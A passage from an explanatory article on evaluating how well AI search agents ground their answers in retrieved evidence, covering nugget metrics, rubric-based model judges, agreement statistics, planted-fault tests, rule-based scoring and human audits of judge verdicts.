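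Nuggets were still much better than ordinary relevance labels. For individual report requests, the correlation between relevance scores and report quality was between −0.02 and 0.14. On a second benchmark with simpler questions, relevance labels did about as well as nuggets in some comparisons, probably because one good document was often enough.

### The earlier problem cases

The table applies the methods to cases that the answer-string check gets wrong. Its entries are inferences from the evidence above, since no study has tested all the methods on the same runs.

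| Problem case | Embedding similarity | Entailment on the agent's answer | Claims or nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page says "the FBI" and the gold answer is the full name | Mostly repaired | Mostly repaired | Mostly repaired |
| A page calls Linda Lingle a Republican, but nothing says she was the sixth governor | Remains | Repaired only if the answer states the link | Repaired if the link is a separate claim or nugget |
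| The winemaking article mentions Vesuvius | Reduced | Repaired if the answer mentions the eruption | Repaired if a claim or nugget mentions the eruption |
| No record states the bakery's total | Remains | Remains unless the model can calculate | Repaired if the test checks the daily records and the sum |
| The agent answers from memory, but a page supports the answer | Remains | Remains | Remains |

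When an agent replies only "Titus" or "Republican", an entailment model has very little to test. The evaluator has to combine the question and answer into a full statement, such as "Titus was emperor when Vesuvius buried Pompeii". Otherwise the model may accept any passage that mentions Titus.

### What support leaves out

An agent could have answered the question about the emperor with "Vesuvius buried Pompeii in the autumn of A.D. 79." The evidence supports every claim in this answer, but the answer doesn't name the emperor. If a score measures only the share of claims that are supported, an agent can raise it by saying less. The answer would lose points on a nugget test for omitting Titus, but only because someone put him on the list of expected facts. People can write such a list for a report, but what belongs on the list for a recommendation depends on what the user cares about.

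A supported answer may also be a poor choice. In *TRACE*, annotators found that 91% of the keyword system's quotations were supported, but its first recommendation was the expected place only 26% of the time, and they rated its answers 1.55 out of 5 for informativeness. The language model without extra retrieval had fewer supported quotations (77%), but it recommended the expected place 53% of the time and scored 3.55 for informativeness. When other suitable places also counted as correct, every system's success rate rose by 9 to 14 percentage points, and the language model stayed well ahead.

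Checking claims one by one also doesn't reveal what an answer omits. Suppose one reviewer praises a speaker's sound and another reports that the speaker broke after a month. An agent that mentions only the first review makes a supported claim but gives bad advice. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate label for evidence that supports a claim until omitted context undermines that support, but its method doesn't solve the problem.

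All these methods compare texts, so they can't show where an answer came from. In an experiment in *Beyond Relevance*, a model wrote articles about major events of 2015 to 2023 from retrieved videos. The articles covered 87% to 91% of the required information with all ten retrieval set-ups. Set-ups that found more of that information tended to produce articles with slightly less of it. The researchers suspect that the model already had information about the events. Testing that would require removing or altering the videos, as the intervention studies did with documents.

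## How reliable are model judges that grade grounding with a rubric?

Every claim in an answer can be supported even if the answer leaves out the one review that should have changed the recommendation. To notice the omission, a grader has to compare the question, the answer and the tool output. Developers often give this job to a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answer or run. They usually give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria that it applies one by one.

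### What the judge sees

The checks a judge can make depend on the information the developer gives it. Each row of the table adds something to the row above.

| The judge sees | It can check | It still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the answer | Whether the answer is complete and plausible | Whether any source supports it |
| Also a reference answer | Whether the two agree | Details that the reference leaves out |
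| Also the tool output | Whether the retrieved text supports the answer | How the agent searched |
| Also the rest of the run | Which searches the agent made and which pages it opened | Whether the answer would change without a page |

Many published accuracy figures for judges come from set-ups without the tool output, so they are not evidence about grounding.

### A rubric for one recommendation

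Suppose a user has saved six speakers on a shopping site and asks which one to buy for less than $40, mainly for its sound. The agent recommends one that costs $32, adds that reviewers praise its sound, and calls it the best-rated of the six. A grounding rubric for this question could have four items:

1. The tool output shows that the recommended speaker costs less than $40.
2. The tool output supports every reason the answer gives for its choice.
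3. The tool output includes the price and rating of all six speakers.
4. If a retrieved review reports that the recommended speaker stopped working, the answer mentions it.

The rubric doesn't require a particular speaker, so two agents can recommend different speakers and both pass. Suppose the tool output lists all six speakers as the agent describes them, but one reviewer reports that the recommended speaker broke after a month. The answer would then meet items 1 to 3 but fail item 4.

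Each rubric item must be one that two careful people would judge the same way. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected human-written rubrics to test judges on and had to drop about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Some depended on subjective preference or missing information, and others combined several independent conditions. For example, "the speaker is a good choice" would fail because it depends on taste, and nobody can verify "the price is up to date" unless the rubric names a date or a source.

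### Combining the verdicts

A developer can average the verdicts, which gives the speaker answer 3 out of 4, or require every item to pass, which gives it 0. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for agents that search the web and case law. Practising attorneys wrote its 413 questions and a rubric for each, with an average of 9.4 criteria weighted from 1 to 3. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available weight but gave a fully correct answer to only 42.9% of the questions.

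Partial credit is weak evidence of grounding. Without any tools, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 63.0% of the rubric's weight, although its share of fully correct answers fell to 8.7%. The benchmark also has a source check, which fails the whole answer if a cited web address is invalid or doesn't lead to the claimed authority. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed this check. On one question, Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met every criterion but cited no authority.

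#### How errors add up

When every item must pass, small errors by the judge can add up to a large one. Let $a$ be the chance that the judge accepts a criterion that the answer meets, and $b$ the chance that it accepts one that the answer doesn't meet. If the rubric has $k$ items, the answer fails $u$ of them, and the judge's errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{the judge passes the answer}) = a^{\,k-u}\, b^{\,u}.$$

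*Legal Research Bench* provides realistic values for $a$ and $b$. The attorneys passed 67.7% of the items in a test set. The main judge, GPT-5.4, wrongly failed 7.0% of all items and wrongly passed 5.6%, so $a = 1 - 7.0/67.7 = 90\%$ and $b = 5.6/32.3 = 17\%$.

| Items in the rubric | Answer meets all | Answer fails one | Answer fails two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | 12% | 2% |
| 9 | 37% | 7% | 1% |

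Requiring every item to pass therefore lets few bad answers through, but it can reject many good ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the attorneys as often as GPT-5.4 did, but it wrongly failed 14% of the criteria that answers had met. By the same formula, a perfect answer with nine items would pass only 25% of the time. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 partly because its two kinds of error were more balanced.

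A model judge's errors probably cluster, with several on one difficult answer and none on most others. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' overall verdict on 39 of 45 answers, which is more than we would expect if its errors were independent.

Scores from rubrics of different lengths aren't comparable. The share of fully correct answers fell from 41.8% on questions with up to six criteria to 15.2% on questions with 13 or more. Longer rubrics probably belong to harder questions, but they also give the judge more chances to make a mistake.

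### Agreement with people

Studies usually report how well a judge agrees with people as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Legal Research Bench*, three attorneys and three model judges each graded 341 rubric items. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of them. GPT-5.4 and the attorneys each passed about two thirds of the items, so they would have agreed on 55.8% by chance, which gives a kappa of $(0.874 - 0.558)/(1 - 0.558) = 0.715$. Kappa was between 0.708 and 0.726 for the three model judges and 0.644 for the attorneys.

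The judges' apparent lead over the attorneys rests on an uneven comparison. Each judge's kappa measures agreement with the majority of three attorneys, while the attorneys' figure, according to the paper's table, measures agreement between pairs. On average, two attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the items. When three people split two to one, only one pair in three agrees, so if $x$ is the share of unanimous items, then $x + (1-x)/3 = 0.834$ and $x$ is about 75%. The average attorney must then have matched the majority on about 92% of the items, which is more than GPT-5.4 did, but the 92% is inflated because each attorney's own vote counts towards the majority. The paper's text, unlike its table, describes the 83.4% as agreement with the majority, which would put the judges ahead. The safest reading is that GPT-5.4 was about as good as another attorney.

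Drozdov and colleagues also found that each judge agreed least with the attorneys on answers from its own provider's models. They treat this as evidence that judges don't favour those models, but a judge that was too lenient towards them would also disagree with the attorneys more often. It therefore matters whether the judges were more lenient or harsher than the attorneys, which Drozdov and colleagues don't report.

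#### Why kappas from different studies don't compare

Kappa depends on how many criteria are met as well as on how good the judge is. A judge that accepts 90% of the criteria that answers meet and rejects 90% of those they don't has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the criteria are met. If 90% are met, the judge is still right 90% of the time, but its kappa drops to 0.59 because two graders who pass most criteria will often agree by chance.

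Agreement also depends on which items are graded. In the study by Peng and colleagues, two groups of human annotators reached a kappa of 0.808, compared with the attorneys' 0.644. But the annotators used criteria that had already been screened for ambiguity, and many of those criteria concerned formatting or numbers rather than points of law.

### Accuracy on single criteria

Peng and colleagues avoid some of these problems by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. Guessing scores 50% on this measure. Their test, RuVerBench, has 2,458 criteria with human labels. About two thirds concern research reports, and the rest concern complete runs by coding agents. The runs are about seven times as long as the reports.

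| Judge | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges score close to the human annotators. The human scores may be slightly too high, because the final labels came from the annotators' own labels after discussion of disagreements.

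The judges grading research reports saw only the question and the report, so they could check whether the report gave a particular fact but not whether the agent had found it anywhere. The coding runs include what the tools returned, so they are closer to a test of grounding, even though research reports seem more relevant to search agents. Every judge except the weakest did worse on the coding runs.

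#### Batching, voting and instructions

Checking one criterion per call is expensive, so developers often put several in one call. This changed accuracy only slightly for research reports. For coding runs, all six judges in this part of the study lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. The speaker rubric may have the same problem, because it has four items and could come with a long tool output.

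Running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped more on coding runs than on reports. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. Further votes add little because voting averages out random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

Judges that use different models may be better at correcting each other's mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made mostly different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding runs. Peng and colleagues don't test a vote among different models, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

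The researchers read the wrong verdicts and found two common patterns. Sometimes the judge accepted partial evidence. With the speaker rubric, this would mean passing item 3 when the tool output covered only four of the six speakers. At other times the judge added requirements that weren't in the rubric. An example would be failing item 4 because the answer said "died after a month" rather than "stopped working".

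The balance between these errors depends on the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding runs and more permissive on reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was fairly permissive on coding runs and strict on reports. So a judge's error rates can change with the kind of question, as the answer-string check's do. Telling a judge to be strict doesn't reliably improve its accuracy. On coding runs, that instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

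### Planted faults

A judge can do well on clear criteria and still overlook a mistake that no criterion describes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested this by taking runs and reports from research agents and planting one fault in each. Two people checked that the altered version contained the fault and that the original did not. A judge then scored the two versions separately, and the fault counted as detected only if the original got a higher score.

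| Place of the fault | Cases | Best judge | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

Under this rule, a judge that gives both versions 8 out of 10 has missed the fault, so 50% is not the chance level for these rates. Judges that use only a few round numbers will produce many such ties. The test therefore shows that judges often overlook a single fault in a long text, but it doesn't show that they often prefer the faulty version.

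GPT-5.4 detected 37.0% of the faults that the study classes as groundedness problems, and the best judge for those faults, Claude Opus 4.7, detected 51.9%. GPT-5.4 did much better on structural faults in tool use, detecting 90.9%, though there were only about 11 of them.

Judges did better in every comparison when they scored individual steps or short parts of a report instead of the whole. GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for reasoning faults and from 38.0% to 55.3% for reports. Some faults became harder to detect, such as a report drifting off topic, because the judge needs the whole text to notice them. The test doesn't measure how many false alarms a judge raises when checking a sound run step by step.

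Rubrics raised detection in reports for all the judges in this comparison, by up to 33.7 points, but had mixed effects on detecting reasoning faults. Part of the gain could come from having fewer exact ties, because the rubric score averages several criteria instead of using a single overall score.

### Correct details that the reference leaves out

A badly written rule can make a judge penalise an agent for finding more evidence. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *NEIGHBOR*, describe an agent that answers residents' questions about matters such as repairs and service charges by searching documents and looking up the resident's own records. An expert and a model judge each scored 350 answers, 50 from each of seven systems, against a reference answer. The expert's rules allowed extra details that did not contradict the reference, but the judge's rules counted a contact, address, clause or amount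 as fabricated if it was not in the reference or implied by the question.

One question concerned a regional fee regulation. The reference answer only pointed to a separate pricing policy, while three versions of the agent gave the same rates per square metre. The expert gave each agent answer 8 out of 10 for avoiding fabrication, but the judge gave them 2 or 3.

Over all the answers, the judge's scores for avoiding fabrication were 0.68 points below the expert's for models without tools and 2.29 points below for systems with tools. This changed the winner:

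| Version of the agent | Expert's overall score | Judge's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and records | 7.74 | 5.80 |
| Documents only | 7.16 | 6.04 |

The judge's ranking of the seven systems still correlated with the expert's at 0.93. The correlation could be this high despite a mistake at the top of the ranking because the other systems were far enough apart for both graders to put them in a similar order.

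The expert may have been wrong about some details. Neither grader received the tool output, so the expert could not confirm the rates, and a rule that allows anything the reference doesn't contradict will also allow invented details. Yang and colleagues suggest either writing an explicit rule about extra details or giving the judge the retrieved passages, but only the passages let the judge tell retrieved details from invented ones.

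### When the judge already knows the answer

A judge's own knowledge can override the reference answer it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the reference provided. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type from another question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because it rejected answers that matched the wrong reference.

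When the swapped reference agreed with the judge's own knowledge, the drop almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the instructions but tended not to when the reference contradicted that knowledge. They followed swapped references more often on facts that change quickly, probably because their knowledge of those facts was less firm.

Newer judges have much less of this problem. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same test. A more direct instruction only reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points, and asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. The test is somewhat artificial, since a person might well question a reference that makes no sense.

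For grounding, the corresponding mistake would be to accept a claim because it matches what the judge learned in training. Such a judge might pass the answer "Vesuvius" to a question about what destroyed Pompeii, even if the only evidence is the winemaking article. Lee and colleagues didn't test judges with tool output, but a developer could do so with altered pages, much as Search-G1's replacement test does for agents. If the judge approves "Vesuvius" when every page names Etna, it isn't grading from the pages.

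### Lists and counts

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoQA*, found that GPT-OSS-120B made simpler errors when grading answers about property in Chinese cities. It rejected correct lists because the items were in a different order from the reference, and it accepted lists as answers to "how many" questions.

These errors barely affected the totals. For four agents, the accuracy measured by the judge was within 0.31 percentage points of the accuracy measured by exact match. The paper doesn't report how many errors there were, but wrong rejections and wrong acceptances can cancel out in an average, just as missed evidence and false credit can in the answer-string check.

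Zhang and colleagues conclude that exact match is the most reliable measure for their benchmark, which is reasonable because a database and stored map results determine each answer. For other benchmarks, a rubric could state that order doesn't matter and that a count must be a number. The developer could then test whether the judge follows those rules.

### The same judges on another agent

Two model judges can agree well on one agent's answers and badly on another's. In *AstronautBench*, Yu and Tian (2026) had agents play *Outer Wilds*, a game about exploring a small solar system. After each of eight rounds, each agent answered the same 164 questions about the game and cited moments from its own play as support. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon judged whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether the cited moments supported it.

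| Agent | Kappa for correctness | Kappa for grounding | Agreement on grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.97 | 0.83 | 92.4% of 275 answers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.99 | 0.29 | 61.8% of 76 answers |

The values for correctness are high partly because the agents left most questions unanswered, which counted as agreement. The fall in the values for grounding is not just an effect of how kappa is calculated, since the raw agreement rate also dropped by about 30 points. But every round used the same questions, so the samples contain less independent information than their sizes suggest.

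Yu and Tian trace the disagreement to how the second agent cited its evidence. It often cited moments when it was moving, and these citations failed an automatic check of its position at the start of the cited stretch. The judges differed on what to do when one of several citations failed, and only one asked for more images when a stretch was long. The rubric left these decisions to the judges, who had to make them far more often with this agent's citations.

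After the last round, one judge counted 6 of the Gemini agent's answers as correct and grounded, and the other counted 11. Both judges are recent and very capable models, so a better model would not necessarily have solved the problem, but a clearer rule about failed citations might have. No person checked the verdicts, so it is unknown which judge was more accurate, or whether both were wrong on the answers where they agreed.

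### A document the agent never opened

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives the clearest example of a judge with too little information. An agent working with a simulated company's records had to find out whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had appeared on the company wiki on a particular day. The agent answered that there was no such page, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it.

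Flynt gave two judges the question and the agent's incorrect answer. Kimi K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 and praised its reasoning, and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Neither could have known which pages the agent had opened. This is a single case, and it doesn't show how a judge would do if it also had the full run or the correct answer. The correct answer would have immediately exposed the mistake.

GroundEval replaces the judge with fixed rules. Someone first approves a machine-readable list of what an agent must check for each question and which records it may use, and a program then compares the recorded run with that list. For questions about whether something is missing, the search counts for 70% of the score and the answer for 30%. This run got 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the search, so its total score was $0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 0.273 = 0.19$.

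The rules give the same result every time, and they can catch an agent that is right by luck. If the page hadn't existed, the agent would have been correct but would still have lost points for not looking in the right places. Even a judge that sees the full run could miss this gap in the search, because a page the agent never found doesn't appear in the run. The judge has to know from somewhere else that the agent should have checked the page.

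The method's main limit is that it needs a list of everything the agent should have read. The simulated company has a complete record of 22,530 events, so a program can work out where a missing page would have been. For the speaker question, a developer can list the six saved products and require the agent to look at each one. But nobody can make such a list if the user asks for the best speaker on the market. A required list can also penalise an agent that finds the same fact elsewhere, as happens with gold documents.

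The method needs software to record the agent's tool calls and a person to review each list. Opening the right page also doesn't prove that the agent understood it. Fixed rules suit rubric items about the search, such as item 3 of the speaker rubric, while a judge is better suited to deciding whether a review supports a claim.

### Safeguards

#### Giving the judge the right evidence

A judge of grounding needs the tool output, but a long run may produce more text than the judge can read reliably. To check whether the cited passages support the agent's reasons, the judge needs only those passages. For item 4 of the speaker rubric, however, it has to go through all the retrieved reviews, in several parts if necessary, because an agent that ignores a bad review won't cite it. The results on batching and planted faults both support giving the judge one criterion and a manageable piece of text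 at a time.

#### Auditing and correcting the scores

People should also grade a sample of runs covering the new kind of question and every agent being compared. *AstronautBench* shows why a sample from one agent isn't enough. The graders should see the same evidence as the model judge, and at least two people should label each run, since even the attorneys often disagreed.

In an invented example, people label 200 runs of the speaker agent on different requests:

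| | Judge passes the run | Judge fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded, 120 runs** | 108 | 12 |
| **Not grounded, 80 runs** | 16 | 64 |

The judge passes 90% of grounded runs and 20% of ungrounded runs. Suppose it passes 55% of 1,000 new runs of the same kind. The correction used earlier for the answer-string check gives an estimated grounded share of $(0.55 - 0.20)/(0.90 - 0.20) = 50\%$.

The 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way. More than half of the variance comes from having only 80 ungrounded runs in the sample. Labelling four times as many of these runs would reduce the margin to about 6 points. If every rubric item must pass, the audit should compare overall verdicts. Item errors cluster, so the error rate for single items doesn't predict how often the overall verdict is wrong.

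#### Spreading the sample over many questions

Repeated runs on the same question add less information than they seem to, because an easy question tends to produce several successes and a hard one several failures. If a sample has $n$ runs, with $m$ runs per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results of runs on the same question, it is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

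independent runs. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, give a striking example. They had 520 runs of agents working in a computer terminal, but these covered only 13 tasks and the correlation was 0.43. The sample was worth about 30 independent runs. An audit of 200 different questions is therefore much more informative than one of ten questions with 20 runs each.

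#### Sending uncertain cases to people

A judge doesn't have to decide every case. Gan and colleagues let it handle only the runs it is confident about, while people review the rest. Their method works as follows:

1. People label runs from a range of tasks, and the judge gives each run a probability of success.
2. A program tries 40 cut-offs. Below the cut-off, the judge would reject a run without human review.
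3. For each cut-off, the program repeatedly draws a new sample of tasks and calculates how many of the rejected runs had in fact succeeded.
4. It chooses the cut-off that rejects the most runs while keeping this error within a set limit, such as 10%, in nearly all the samples.

Drawing whole tasks instead of single runs accounts for the correlation between runs of the same task. On one set of web tasks, a standard method that ignores this correlation indicated that the judge could decide 98% of the runs with an error of at most 20%. The method is supposed to keep the chance of exceeding that limit to 5% or less, but when the researchers resampled the tasks, the error exceeded it 17.5% of the time.

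How much reviewing a judge can safely take over can depend heavily on the kind of task. With a limit of 10%, a small judge trained for the purpose could decide 30% of the runs on a set of customer-service tasks and 59% on a set of web tasks. At six minutes per review, that saves about 30 and 59 hours of work per 1,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, could decide 70% of the web runs but none of the customer-service runs.

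The study measures task completion, so the percentages may be quite different for grounding. The method saved work mostly by rejecting failures, and people still had to review nearly every run that looked successful. For grounding, those runs include the plausible but unsupported answers that most need human review.

The judge also needs access to whatever determines the right verdict. On a large set of code-repair tasks, it could not safely decide any run, because success depended on hidden tests whose results were not in the record. When Gan and colleagues moved a judge to a field it had not been trained on, they still used human-labelled tasks from that field to set the cut-off.
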